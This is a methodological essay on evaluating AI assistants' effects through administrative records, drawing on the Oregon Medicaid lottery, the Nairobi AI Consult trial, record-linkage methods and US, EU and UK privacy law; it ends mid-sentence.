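Suppose records cover 70% of users and show that an assistant raised the share with controlled blood pressure by 4 percentage points. If it lowered that share by 6 points among the other 30%, perhaps by discouraging visits to a free clinic, the overall gain would be only 1 point (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6). In principle, the effect on people missing from the records could be anything from −100 to 100 points, so the overall effect could be anywhere from about −27 to 33 points. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence or assumptions about the missing people.

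A comparison among people the records cover can still be fair, as long as the assistant doesn't change who is covered. If it helps sick people apply for insurance, for example, their claims will start to appear and its users will look less healthy. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) used credit files to study a lottery for public health insurance. They avoided this problem by including only people who already had a credit file before the lottery, 68.5% of those who had signed up. The credit bureau could still find more than 97% of these people 19 months later, so the comparison was fair, though it did not cover the other 31.5%.

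A study's own rules can also exclude people. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult left out patients whom researchers could not contact afterwards, probably including some of the poorest. Agweyu and colleagues also caution that the trial's private, urban clinics may not resemble rural or public ones. The clinics already audited their care regularly, so the same tool might help more in places with lower standards.

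Small groups can be missing from published data even when the underlying records are complete. To protect confidentiality, agencies often withhold counts below a threshold, such as 10. Suppose two clinics each had 12 hospital admissions last year. With an assistant, admissions fall to 8 at the first clinic and stay at 12 at the second. The published table shows a blank for the first and 12 for the second. A researcher who drops the blank will find no change, because the first clinic's improvement removed it from the data.

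### Most civil cases are in state courts

The studies of AI and self-represented litigants used federal records, but state courts handle most civil cases in the United States. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) estimates from the courts' own figures that they received about 66 million cases in 2022. About 13 million were civil cases of the kind Pew calls "community and business", such as debts, evictions and wills. Cohen-Sasson studied 2.8 million federal cases, or about 156,000 a year. An older source, Gallagher Law Library's *State Court Statistics* (2009), puts the state courts' share of US cases of all types at 95%.

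Most people without lawyers in the federal data were plaintiffs, while in state courts, according to Pew, most community and business claims involve a business suing an individual, often for $5,200 or less. A defendant in a debt case may need an assistant mainly to tell her that she must respond before the deadline to avoid a default judgment. An assistant could therefore help many state defendants without raising federal plaintiffs' win rates much, or the reverse.

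Switching to state records is difficult because no state or territory had complete data for 2022, and six states had none that the national project could publish. Pew Charitable Trusts filled the gaps with averages from places that did report. A different method gave a total of 72 million cases, and the landlord-tenant share ranged from 3% to 7% depending on the method. A researcher who wanted to know whether an assistant prevented evictions would do better to choose one state or county with good records, though the result might not hold elsewhere.

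### Too few events to compare

An assistant can hardly distort a record of a death or a hospital admission, but few patients at an ordinary clinic die or go into hospital within weeks. Suppose an assistant reduces the share who do from 0.35% to 0.28%. That one-fifth reduction would matter a great deal across a country. These rates are close to those in the Nairobi trial, where 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went into hospital.

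Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.0035 and *p*₂ = 0.0028,

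*n* = 7.84 × 0.00628 / 0.00000049 ≈ 100,500

With 100,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 350 events in one group and 280 in the other. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary with a standard deviation of about √(350 + 280), or 25. The expected difference of 70 is 2.8 standard deviations, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula. With about 4,700 patients in each group, as in Nairobi, researchers would expect about 16 events in one group and 13 in the other, and would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the difference.

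Agweyu and colleagues report, based on simulations run after the first results, that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The calculation above gives about 200,000 across both groups, but this number depends heavily on the assumed effect. Detecting a fall from 0.35% to 0.25% would take only about 94,000 patients in total.

These figures apply to trials that randomize patients individually. When a trial randomizes clinicians instead, the usual correction multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the share of variation that lies between clinicians. The Nairobi trial had about 91 patients per clinical officer, so even if *ρ* were only 0.001, it would need about 110,000 patients per group.

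The trial would also need many more officers. With 52 officers per group, adding patients raises *m*, the number of patients per officer, so even an unlimited number of patients would provide no more information than 52/0.001, or 52,000, patients randomized individually. At 91 patients per officer, the trial would need about 1,200 officers per group.

A study that is too small will usually find no significant difference in deaths, whether the assistant prevents them, slightly increases them or has no effect. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues warn that their own trial provides little information about rare harms.

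A study needs fewer patients if they are at higher risk. If the rates were 3.5% and 2.8%, about 9,800 people per group would be enough. But a result for frail patients might not apply to healthier ones. Another way to reduce the number of patients is to combine rare events with common ones, as the Nairobi trial did in its main outcome, treatment failure. This gives more events to compare, but it counts a return visit for a lingering cough as much as a death. Agweyu and colleagues call it an open question which main outcome suits a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care.

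### One lottery, several kinds of evidence

Other benefits do not appear in institutional records even when they are common. An assistant may save someone an hour on a form, help her understand her diagnosis or reassure her that a symptom is harmless. She may also value being heard. The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment shows that a program can look useful in one source of data and useless in another.

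In 2008, Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nearly 90,000 people signed up, so the state drew names by lottery. Many winners did not apply or did not qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 25 percentage points. The researchers divided the differences in outcomes between winners and losers by about 0.25 to estimate the effect of coverage on people who got it because they won.

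Finkelstein and colleagues studied roughly the first year, using official records and a postal survey. For *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), Baicker, Taubman and colleagues interviewed and examined 12,229 people in the Portland area after about two years. The table's figures for emergency department visits come from Portland-area hospital records covering about 18 months, as reported in *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary of the results from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

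| Evidence | Control group | Effect of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records: any admission | 6.7% | 2.1 points higher |
| Hospital records: emergency visits per person | 1.02 | 0.41 higher |
| Credit files: medical bill sent to a collection agency | 28.1% | 6.4 points lower |
| Credit files: late payment on a loan or card | 36.6% | No detectable change |
| Death records | 0.8% | No detectable change |
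| Examination: high blood pressure | 16.3% | No detectable change |
| Questionnaire: signs of depression | 30.0% | 9.2 points lower |
| Survey: own health good or better | 54.8% | 13.3 points higher |

Insurance probably let people get care they had gone without, but someone with only the hospital records might conclude that it made them sicker. The credit files show relief from medical debt and no change in late payments, but a quarter of the people in that sample had no open credit, so their files could not show a late payment. Credit files also leave out loans from relatives and pawnbrokers. In the survey, coverage reduced by 15 percentage points the share of people who had borrowed money or skipped other bills to pay for medical care.

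The physical measurements were too imprecise to rule out useful health gains from insurance, although they showed little improvement. Coverage raised the share of people taking diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points. Earlier trials found that such drugs lower glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, by about 1 percentage point, so the expected drop in the average was only about 0.05 points (5.4% of 1). Baicker and colleagues estimated a change of 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11, so they could have missed an improvement of the expected size. Deaths were rarer still, and even with 74,922 people, the estimate was compatible with a death rate about 0.7 percentage points lower or 0.4 points higher.

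Self-reports had gaps too. In *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (2014), Taubman, Allen and colleagues note that survey answers had shown no significant effect of Medicaid on emergency visits. Oregon did not routinely collect data on these visits, so the researchers obtained them through the state's hospital association. Those data showed a 40% increase in visits that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

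The improvement in how people rated their own health is the hardest result to interpret. About two-thirds of it appeared in a survey about a month after coverage was approved, before people had started using more care. Insurance may have brought immediate relief from worry, which is a real benefit. It may also have made people describe the same health more favourably. Finkelstein and colleagues say much of the improvement may reflect a general sense of well-being. Happiness also rose in the first-year survey, but Baicker and colleagues found no detectable change in happiness after two years.

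When an assistant reassures people, the main evidence of their relief is what they say, and the assistant can influence that. A medical record can show whether the reassurance was justified, for example if a lump that a chatbot called harmless turned out to be cancer, but not how much the relief benefited the person. Understanding and time saved are easier to measure. A nurse who doesn't know which patients had the assistant can ask each patient to explain their diagnosis without its help, and researchers can time people as they fill in a form.

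### What the user wanted

An institution's goals may differ from the user's. Suppose a tenant knows she will lose her home and wants three more weeks to find another. An assistant helps her negotiate the delay, and the court then orders her eviction. The docket shows a loss, although she got the extra time she wanted. Such mismatches are a serious objection to using institutional records as a general measure of whether assistants help people.

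One reply is that researchers can choose a record to match each user's goal. Before anyone gets the assistant, each person states what she wants and by when, and someone outside the study team chooses the record that would show whether she got it. For the tenant, that would be the date she moved out instead of the judgment. Researchers then randomly assign the assistant and compare the share of goals met in each group. Setting both goals and records in advance prevents the assistant from influencing the goals and researchers from picking whichever records make it look best.

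Baicker and colleagues, who studied Oregon's health insurance lottery, point out that insurance is meant to protect people from ruinous bills as well as to improve their health. Coverage reduced the share of people who spent more than 30% of their income on medical care by 4.5 percentage points, from 5.5% in the control group. Someone who entered the lottery for financial security could therefore have gained what she wanted even if her blood pressure never changed, and a record of her blood pressure alone would miss that benefit.

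Researchers can use records to check whether someone kept a home, passed an exam or paid off a debt. But some goals have no matching record, such as when a grieving man wants someone to listen at three in the morning. Asking him whether the assistant helped may be the only option, even though records were supposed to replace self-reports.

Even when a record shows that people got what they wanted, they may not have benefited, because people sometimes want things that don't help them. A patient with a viral infection may want antibiotics, and a prescription record would show that she got them. Her goal would be met, but the drugs would not treat the virus and could cause side effects. To show that she benefited, researchers would also need evidence about her health, even if she had asked only for the drugs.

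Good advice can change what a person wants to do. Suppose an assistant correctly tells 20 people who want to sue that the legal deadline has passed, and they drop cases they would have lost. A count of goals met would show no benefit, although each person saved the filing fee and months of effort. Letting users revise their goals after the conversation would capture this benefit, but it would also credit an assistant that talked people out of claims they could have won. An independent lawyer who didn't know which people had the assistant could review the abandoned cases and judge whether each claim was too late, but not whether being heard in court would have been worth the fee to someone who expected to lose.

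## Linking conversations to records within privacy law

Even when a record covers the right people and shows what they wanted, a researcher must still know which entries belong to people who used the assistant. The developer holds the conversations, while a school, hospital or employer holds the records of outcomes. Court dockets are largely public, but most institutions cannot freely share their records with a developer, and the developer cannot freely share its users' conversations.

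The researcher therefore needs record linkage, which means deciding which entries in two datasets belong to the same person or case. One difficulty is that a family may share one account, and a student may use one at home and another at school. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, describe a similar problem in hospital data, where a wrong decision can make one person admitted twice look like two people admitted once each, or the reverse.

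### Exact matching

Exact matching pairs two entries if they agree on a chosen identifier, such as a case number, or on a fixed set of details. Cohen-Sasson used case identifiers to match 97.0% of the complaints he studied to federal court data. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found medical records for all but 13 of the 10,591 patient visits they had consent to study.

A study of an ordinary chatbot would probably do worse, because it would have to link private conversations to records held elsewhere. Neither of these studies had to do that. Cohen-Sasson inferred AI use from the complaint itself, and AI Consult ran inside the clinics' own record system.

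Some countries make exact matching easy. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) describes how Scandinavian countries use one personal number for health care, tax, courts and schools. In the UK, hospitals and tax offices use different numbers, and education data don't reliably include either. A chatbot developer would normally have none of these numbers.

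When records share no identification number, organizations match them by comparing personal details. For *School absence and mental health service referral*, a London mental health trust sent its young patients' names, birth dates and postcodes to England's education department for matching with school records. This can work well on a large scale, as *Evaluation of variation in special educational needs provision* reports that a national database linked 92% of pupils born in the 1990/91 academic year to a hospital record, and 99% of those born in 2004/05.

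A match rate doesn't show how many of the links are correct, and a missing link doesn't always mean that the matching failed. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* gives the example of surgical patients who had no match in US Medicare claims, often because Medicare did not cover them.

### Probabilistic matching

Strict matching rules miss people whose details contain errors. In *Probabilistic record linkage*, Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) try to match two lists of the same four people by first and last name. An exact comparison matches only one of the four, because of differences such as "Steele" and "Steel".

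Probabilistic matching weighs the evidence from several fields instead. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both entries belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the entries belong to different people. It is about 0.5 for sex and far lower for birth date.

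When a field agrees, the odds of a true match are multiplied by *m*/*u*. Here are some plausible values:

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 19,400 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |

If all three details agree, the odds of a match rise by a factor of 190 × 19,400 × 1.98, or about 7.3 million. Suppose researchers are looking for an assistant user in a register of a million people that lists her once. Before they compare any details, the odds that a given entry is hers are about one in a million. If all three details agree, the odds rise to about 7.3 to 1, so the chance that the entry is hers is 7.3/8.3, or about 88%.

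Two entries with the same surname, birth date and sex have only about an 88% chance of belonging to the same person, because some of a million people will match by coincidence. Suppose the researchers look for 1,000 users. About 912 of the users' true entries will agree on all three fields (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99). The researchers also compare each user with about a million strangers, each of whom has a one in 8 million chance of agreeing on all three (0.005 × 0.00005 × 0.5). Those billion comparisons produce about 125 false agreements, so about 912 of the 1,037 agreements, or 88%, are correct.

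The other 88 users have at least one field that disagrees. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is about 0.05 for surname. If a user has changed her surname since the register was compiled, this calculation gives her true entry only a 0.2% chance of being a match. Adding postcode as a fourth field can raise that chance. If postcodes agree for 80% of true pairs and one in 10,000 false pairs, a matching postcode multiplies the odds by 8,000 and raises the chance to 94%.

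A smaller register also helps. If the researchers know which school the user attends and it has 1,000 pupils, the chance that any given record is hers starts at about one in 1,000, and a record that agrees on the original three fields is more than 99.9% likely to be hers. But they won't find her if she has moved to another school.

The calculation assumes that fields agree or disagree independently. Twins violate this assumption because they share a birth date and usually a surname. Sayers and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption often fails, for example when a study uses both postcode and street name.

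Treating every difference as complete disagreement also discards information. *Probabilistic Linking*, an Australian government guide, compares entries for Jon Block, born on 23 November 1965, and John Black, born on 23 November 1963. Both are men, but their addresses differ. An all-or-nothing comparison lowers the odds of a match by a factor of about 340. The guide notes that software would normally count the similar names as partial agreement.

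Researchers usually set two cutoffs. They link pairs above the upper one, reject pairs below the lower one and have a person examine the rest. As *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains, Fellegi and Sunter proved that cutoffs on this kind of odds ratio leave the fewest pairs to examine for any chosen rates of false and missed matches. Doidge and Harron (2018), in *Demystifying probabilistic linkage*, argue that many of the supposed differences between this method and exact matching come from how people apply them.

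### How linkage errors change a result

Suppose a trial randomly gives half of its students an assistant, and 65% of them pass an exam, compared with 60% of the others. Now suppose that 10% of the links in each group are random false matches, so the study gives those students a stranger's result. If 62% of strangers pass, the recorded pass rates are

0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 62 = 64.7% with the assistant

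0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 62 = 60.2% without it

The false matches reduce *b* in the formula *R* = *a* + *bY* + *dT* + *e* by a tenth, so the 5-point effect appears as 4.5 points. If researchers know the error rate, they can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the true effect. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* notes that false matches typically, but not always, push estimates towards zero.

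Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. This happens easily when researchers treat a missing link as evidence about what happened to someone, for example by assuming that anyone without a matching hospital record stayed out of hospital. Suppose every hospital record is accurate and 10% of people are admitted with or without the assistant. The assistant's users gave their full names and birth dates when they signed up, so researchers find 95% of their admissions. People in the comparison group gave fewer details, and researchers find only 80% of theirs. The recorded rates are 9.5% and 8%, so *d* is 1.5 points and the assistant appears to cause admissions.

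*Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* compared random linkage errors with errors concentrated in one hospital, using simulated data on bloodstream infections in two children's intensive care units. Random errors affecting both units barely changed the estimated difference between their infection rates. Concentrated errors made the affected hospital's infection rate look too low and the difference too large. Across the simulations with a 70% match rate, the estimated difference was wrong by up to 38%.

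In practice, linkage errors often affect some groups more than others. Reviews cited in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* found that researchers more often fail to link people from vulnerable groups. Refusals to allow linkage can add to the missing links. For *Disparities in adolescent mental health-related National Health Service presentations in England*, researchers consulted parents and young people, who helped them interpret missing links in light of opt-outs among some minority ethnic groups. A low overall error rate offers little protection if the errors fall mainly on one small group, according to *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies*.

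Researchers can test their links before they look at any results. Doidge and Harron suggest including people who should have no match, so that any link to one of them is false. If the other dataset is a register of deaths, for example, these could be people known to be alive. In a study of an assistant, it would also help to compare match rates between people with and without the assistant, because a difference could make the assistant appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

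### What US law permits

The names and birth dates that make matching possible are also the details privacy law protects most closely. In the United States, the rules depend on who holds the data.

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), schools and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education generally need written consent before they disclose identifiable student records. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, when the right passes to the student.

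FERPA's regulations make an exception for studies that an organization carries out for, or on behalf of, a school in order to improve instruction. A written agreement must limit how the organization uses the data and require it to destroy them afterwards. A school district could use this exception to find out whether a tutoring assistant raises its pupils' exam scores. A developer that wanted the scores for its own purposes probably could not use the exception.

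A school may also release records without consent if it removes identifying details and nobody could reasonably work out who the students are. For education research, the school may attach a code to each record so that researchers can follow the same student over time. But the code may not be based on personal information, and researchers may use it only to match data from the same source, so they can't use it to connect a grade to a chatbot account.

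Health records fall under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds health insurers, most health-care providers and companies that handle data on their behalf. Three of its routes are useful here:

- The patient authorizes the disclosure in writing.
- An ethics or privacy board waives authorization. The privacy risk must be minimal, and the research must be impracticable without both the waiver and the data.
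- The provider shares a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but may include birth dates, treatment dates and ZIP codes. The researcher must agree not to identify or contact anyone.

A limited data set would suit a comparison of clinics with and without an assistant. Researchers would usually need authorization or a waiver to link individual patients to their conversations.

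HIPAA usually doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot, even about their illnesses. The developer's privacy promises, consumer protection law and state privacy laws apply instead. So if a review board waives patient authorization for the use of hospital records, that waiver doesn't give researchers access to the conversations.

### What EU and UK law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every kind of personal data, so it applies to both the conversations and the records. Article 9 prohibits using health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers scientific research that needs the data and has a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people concerned.

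Article 89 describes those safeguards. Researchers must use no more data than they need. They must replace names with codes, or use data that identify nobody, if the study would still work that way. Coded data normally remain personal data for anyone who can reverse the code.

Exam marks are not sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so using them requires only an ordinary legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. But a student who asks a chatbot for help with revision may also mention her depression, and that part of the conversation is health data. Article 9's exception for research relies partly on national law, so a study that is lawful without consent in one member state may need consent in another.

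The European Health Data Space should make medical records easier to obtain across the EU. The regulation that created it entered into force in March 2025, but researchers can't use its main access system yet. The rules on reusing data will apply to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, from March 2029, and to others, such as genomic data, from March 2031.

Under this system, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to supply data for projects that receive a permit from a public body. Permitted purposes include testing and evaluating AI systems used in health care. Researchers will work in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. Patients may opt out without giving a reason, so the data will still have gaps.

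The UK has one legal route for sharing most public records with researchers and another for health records. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, public authorities may share de-identified data for research. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the researchers, the project and the organization that prepares the data. The Act could cover many education and employment records, but it excludes records from health services and adult social care.

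Researchers normally need the patient's consent, or official approval to proceed without it, to use confidential patient information in England and Wales. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent body, advises on applications for this approval. Data protection law also applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made clear that commercial research can count as scientific research and that people can consent to an area of research when its exact purposes aren't yet known.

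Most of these routes give access only to the institution's records. To get the conversations, researchers usually need cooperation from the developer, the users or both.

### Asking for consent

Consent is the simplest legal basis in all three places, and it can let researchers work without the developer's cooperation. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can obtain a machine-readable copy of data they have provided to a company. A participant could download her conversations and give them to the researchers, along with permission to see her grades.

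Some people will refuse to have their conversations linked to their records, and how much this weakens a study depends largely on when researchers ask. If they ask before deciding at random who gets the assistant, refusals can't make the two groups different, so the comparison is fair, though the result may not apply to people who refused.

Asking for consent after students know their results is riskier. Suppose a trial has 200 students in each group, half of each group pass an exam, and the assistant has no effect. In the group without the assistant, 60% of students agree to share their results, whether they passed or failed. Among the assistant's users, 80% of those who passed agree, because they are pleased with their results, but only 40% of those who failed do. The researchers then see 80 passes and 40 failures among the users, a pass rate of 67%, compared with 50% in the other group,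 and the 17-point difference is due entirely to who consented.

In the Nairobi trial, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) declined to take part. Research assistants asked patients in person before they saw a clinician, and the study did not involve their private conversations with a chatbot. People asked to hand over a year of such conversations would probably refuse more often.

### Secure environments and encrypted matching

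Another approach is to make sure that nobody sees both the names and the private details. Harron and colleagues describe systems in Australia, Canada and Wales that do this in slightly different ways. Applied to an assistant, a typical version would work like this:

1. The developer sends a trusted third party its users' names and birth dates, with a code for each user but no conversations.
2. The school sends the same details for its pupils, with its own codes but no grades.
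3. The third party matches the people and creates a new code for each pair.
4. Researchers receive the conversations and grades under the new codes, without names, in a secure environment where staff check every result before it leaves.

Identifying details are much harder to remove from a conversation than from a spreadsheet, because a user may mention her employer, her street and her son's illness. Instead of sending conversations, the developer could send only what the study needs, such as how many days each person used the assistant. Those counts would be enough to study whether people who used it more got better grades, but not which kinds of answer helped.

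Separating the work of matching records from the work of analyzing them also means that researchers who never see the names can't tell whether the links are right. Harron and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever does the matching report how certain each link is and describe the people who could not be linked.

Encrypted matching also hides names from the third party. A simple method is hashing, which turns each name into a string of characters that nobody can directly turn back into the name. The same name always produces the same string, so the third party can look for identical strings. But even a small difference in spelling produces a completely different string, so the third party can't tell that "John" and "Jon" are similar.

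A Bloom filter preserves some of the similarity between names. It breaks a name into overlapping pairs of letters and uses each pair to set certain positions in a row of zeros to one. "Steele" becomes st, te, ee, el and le, while "Steel" becomes st, te, ee and el. The names share four pairs, so their Dice coefficient, a common measure of similarity, is 2 × 4/(5 + 4), or 0.89. The third party calculates a similar figure by comparing which positions are set to one in the two rows, without seeing either name.

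Harron and colleagues report a successful Australian test of Bloom filters on real data, but they call encrypted matching contentious. Errors in a name can't be corrected once it is encrypted, and nobody can inspect a doubtful pair of records to judge whether they belong to the same person. Someone with access to the filters could also guess that the most frequent pattern belongs to the most common surname. Encryption therefore reduces the privacy risk but doesn't by itself take a study outside the GDPR.

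### Randomizing schools, clinics or districts

Researchers can avoid linking conversations to records by randomly choosing which schools, clinics or districts get the assistant. In a school trial, each school reports its average exam score and number of pupils, and the researchers compare schools with the assistant to schools without it. This doesn't require the developer to share conversations or the schools to share individual pupils' grades. Agencies may still withhold the figures for very small schools.

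The Nairobi trial used a related design, in which each clinician's login determined whether AI Consult was available. The researchers still needed individual patients' consent and follow-up calls, but they did not have to match anyone to a chatbot account. Software removed names, contact details and national identification numbers from each entry before it was sent to the language model. Access control failed briefly when a software error gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the comparison group, affecting 45 visits.

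The main drawback is that the effect becomes harder to detect. Suppose an assistant raises its users' scores by 5 points. If 40% of pupils use it in schools that offer it, and 15% of pupils in other schools use something equally good, the average difference between the two groups of schools is only 1.25 points (5 × (0.40 − 0.15)). Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many pupils, even before correcting for the similarity of pupils within a school.

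The developer can help without revealing anything about individuals by reporting only the share of pupils who used the assistant in each group of schools. If a survey also shows how many pupils used similar products, researchers can divide 1.25 by 0.25 to estimate the 5-point effect on users, as the Oregon researchers did for health insurance. The estimate would be too high if the schools that offered the assistant also hired extra mathematics teachers.

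This design is usually the best choice for a school or health system deciding whether to buy an assistant. It measures the effect of offering the assistant, and the law is easiest to satisfy when no personal data are shared. The design can't show which conversations helped or whom they helped, so a developer that wants to improve the assistant's answers would still need linked data.

### Assistants connected to medical and financial records

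Some products now let users connect their own records to an AI assistant. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the United States connect their medical records, and Anthropic began offering a similar connection to some Claude subscribers there. Anthropic's Claude for small business works with a firm's financial records. The developer of such a product may hold both a conversation and a copy of the record under the same account, so nobody has to match names to link them.

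When users connect their health records to an assistant, the developer no longer has to match those users to their records, but it still has no connected records for people who don't use its product, and so no comparison group. Users who connect their records may also be sicker, more organized or more trusting than users who don't. A user who lets the assistant use a record to answer a question has not necessarily agreed to its use in a study. In the United States, HIPAA generally stops protecting a copy of a record once the patient has sent it to a consumer app that isn't working for her doctor or insurer.

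A connection also lets the assistant see the record that researchers might use to judge it. Suppose a study counts patients as healthy if any cholesterol test in the past year was below a set limit. For a patient whose true level is exactly at the limit, each test has about a 50% chance of falling below it. An assistant that reads a high result may suggest a repeat test, which raises her chance of at least one result below the limit to about 75%. The laboratory measured her blood correctly both times and her true level hasn't changed, but *d* is about 25 percentage points for patients like her.

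Bank records have the same weakness. If a study uses the balance on the last day of the month, an assistant that sees a low balance on the 30th may suggest paying a bill two days later. The month-end balance is then higher, but the user owes as much as before.

An assistant can read a person's record without making the evidence unreliable if the outcome comes from another source, such as the phone calls to patients in the Nairobi trial. Researchers could give every participant the assistant and randomly choose who may connect their records to it. They could then test everyone's blood once, on a date set before the study began, and keep the results out of the connected records until the study was over.

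## Delay between the advice and the record

A researcher who has permission to link conversations to records may still have to wait for the records to exist. Suppose an assistant advises a self-employed American plumber in January 2025 to raise his prices. Four delays separate that advice from published evidence about it:

1. Until the effect occurs. His customers accept the new prices or go elsewhere over the following months.
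2. Until someone records it. His tax return for 2025 is due on 15 April 2026, or on 15 October with an extension, so income from January 2025 can go unreported for 21 months.
3. Until the institution releases the data. The tax authority has to process the returns and prepare a file that researchers may use.
4. Until researchers publish their analysis.

The lengths vary widely between records.

| Record | Until someone records the event | An example of the later delays |
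|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Medicare allows providers up to 12 months after the visit | Wennberg and colleagues' 2026 study ends with claims from March 2025 |
| Tax and earnings | US personal returns are due 3.5 to 9.5 months after the year ends | Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 study ends with Danish registers from December 2024 |
| Court cases | Courts log a filing almost at once, but an outcome only when the case ends | Pew's 2024 estimates for state courts describe 2022 |
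| School exams | English students sit A-levels in May and June and get results in August | Strömberg and colleagues' 2026 study ends with exams from June 2025 |

### A 14-day outcome and a 13-month wait

The Nairobi trial of AI Consult counted treatment failures within 14 days of each visit, but the journal accepted the paper 406 days after the first patients enrolled.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
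| Enrolling patients | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 85 |
| Following the last patients | To 30 July 2025 | 14 |
| Judging events, analysing data and writing | To 16 December 2025 | 139 |
| Peer review and revision | To 2 June 2026 | 168 |

People close to the trial could act sooner. By 25 July 2025, two outside academics had used initial results to estimate how many more patients a study of deaths and hospital admissions would need, and stakeholders decided not to extend the trial. Other researchers may have to wait longer. Agweyu and colleagues promise to deposit the anonymized data within 12 months of publication, though researchers can apply for the data earlier.

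The tool used GPT-4o, and by June 2026 OpenAI had released newer models. Agweyu and colleagues specify the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April, so the version may have changed during the trial. They expect newer models to reason better and call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". They also say 14 days may have been too short for some benefits to appear, such as better continuity of care.

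Their caution is reasonable, but a better model might not produce much better results. Experts already approved of 92% of the red-alert advice, but officers ignored it in nearly a quarter of cases. Suppose the tool helps only when officers follow good advice, and they follow it equally often whichever model wrote it. Raising the share of good advice from 92% to 100% would increase the benefit by only about 9% (100/92 ≈ 1.09). A newer model could do more if officers trusted it more, or if it caught mistakes that GPT-4o never flagged, which a review of alerts can't reveal.

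The trial's null result on treatment failure is therefore weak evidence of how well a later model would do. It is more useful for planning the next trial, because treatment failure is rare in these clinics and the officers tend to disregard advice, and neither fact depends much on the model. Researchers could also keep the random assignment running while the developer updates the model, and log the version used at each visit. They could then compare the two groups within each version's period, though each comparison would include fewer patients.

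### Cases that have not finished

Sometimes the effect of the advice has not yet occurred when a researcher checks the records. Statisticians call an observation right-censored if they know only that an event had not happened by a certain date. Cohen-Sasson linked 5,167 complaints filed after ChatGPT's release to federal court data, but his outcome figures cover only the 3,924 cases (about three-quarters) that had finished.

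Finished cases include a disproportionate share of quick outcomes. Suppose people without lawyers file 100 cases a month for three years. Of each month's cases, judges dismiss 60 after 6 months, and the other 40 settle after 24 months. By the end of the third year, judges have dismissed 1,800 cases filed in the first 30 months, but only 480 cases, filed in the first 12 months, have settled. The dismissal rate among finished cases is 1,800/2,280, or 79%, although the true rate is 60%.

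This error can also make two groups with identical prospects appear to differ. Suppose complaints drafted with AI also arrive at 100 a month and end in the same way, but began arriving six months later. They will have produced 1,440 dismissals and 240 settlements, a dismissal rate of 86%, and the 7-point gap between the groups will be due entirely to the filing dates.

Censoring could explain some of the 7.5-point gap in dismissal rates that Cohen-Sasson found, because the complaints he flagged as AI-like tend to be more recent. The invented example doesn't show how much of the gap censoring explains, because real cases don't end on such a regular schedule. Cohen-Sasson says longer observation is needed to tell a lasting difference from an artifact.

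A better measure is the share of all cases filed at least a year ago, finished or not, that judges dismissed within a year of filing. In the example, this is 60% for both groups. Counting only cases that finished within a year would also remove the false gap, but would put the dismissal rate at 100%, because no settlement in the example comes that quickly. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include newer cases for the time they have been observed. It assumes that those cases will end much as older ones did.

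### Predicting the late outcome

When an outcome is years away, researchers can try to predict it from a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for it. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction. Simulated hindsight also replaces a future outcome with a predicted one, but the surrogate index bases its prediction on data from people whose outcomes are already known.

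It needs two sets of data. The trial shows who received the treatment and how their early measures changed, but not the late outcome. A set of older records shows the early measures and the late outcome for other people. The researchers then take three steps:

1. In the older records, they estimate how the early measures *S* and background characteristics *X* predict the late outcome *Y*. The surrogate index is this prediction, E[*Y* | *S*, *X*].
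2. They calculate the index for everyone in the trial.
3. They subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

With two early measures and a simple linear prediction, the estimated late effect is

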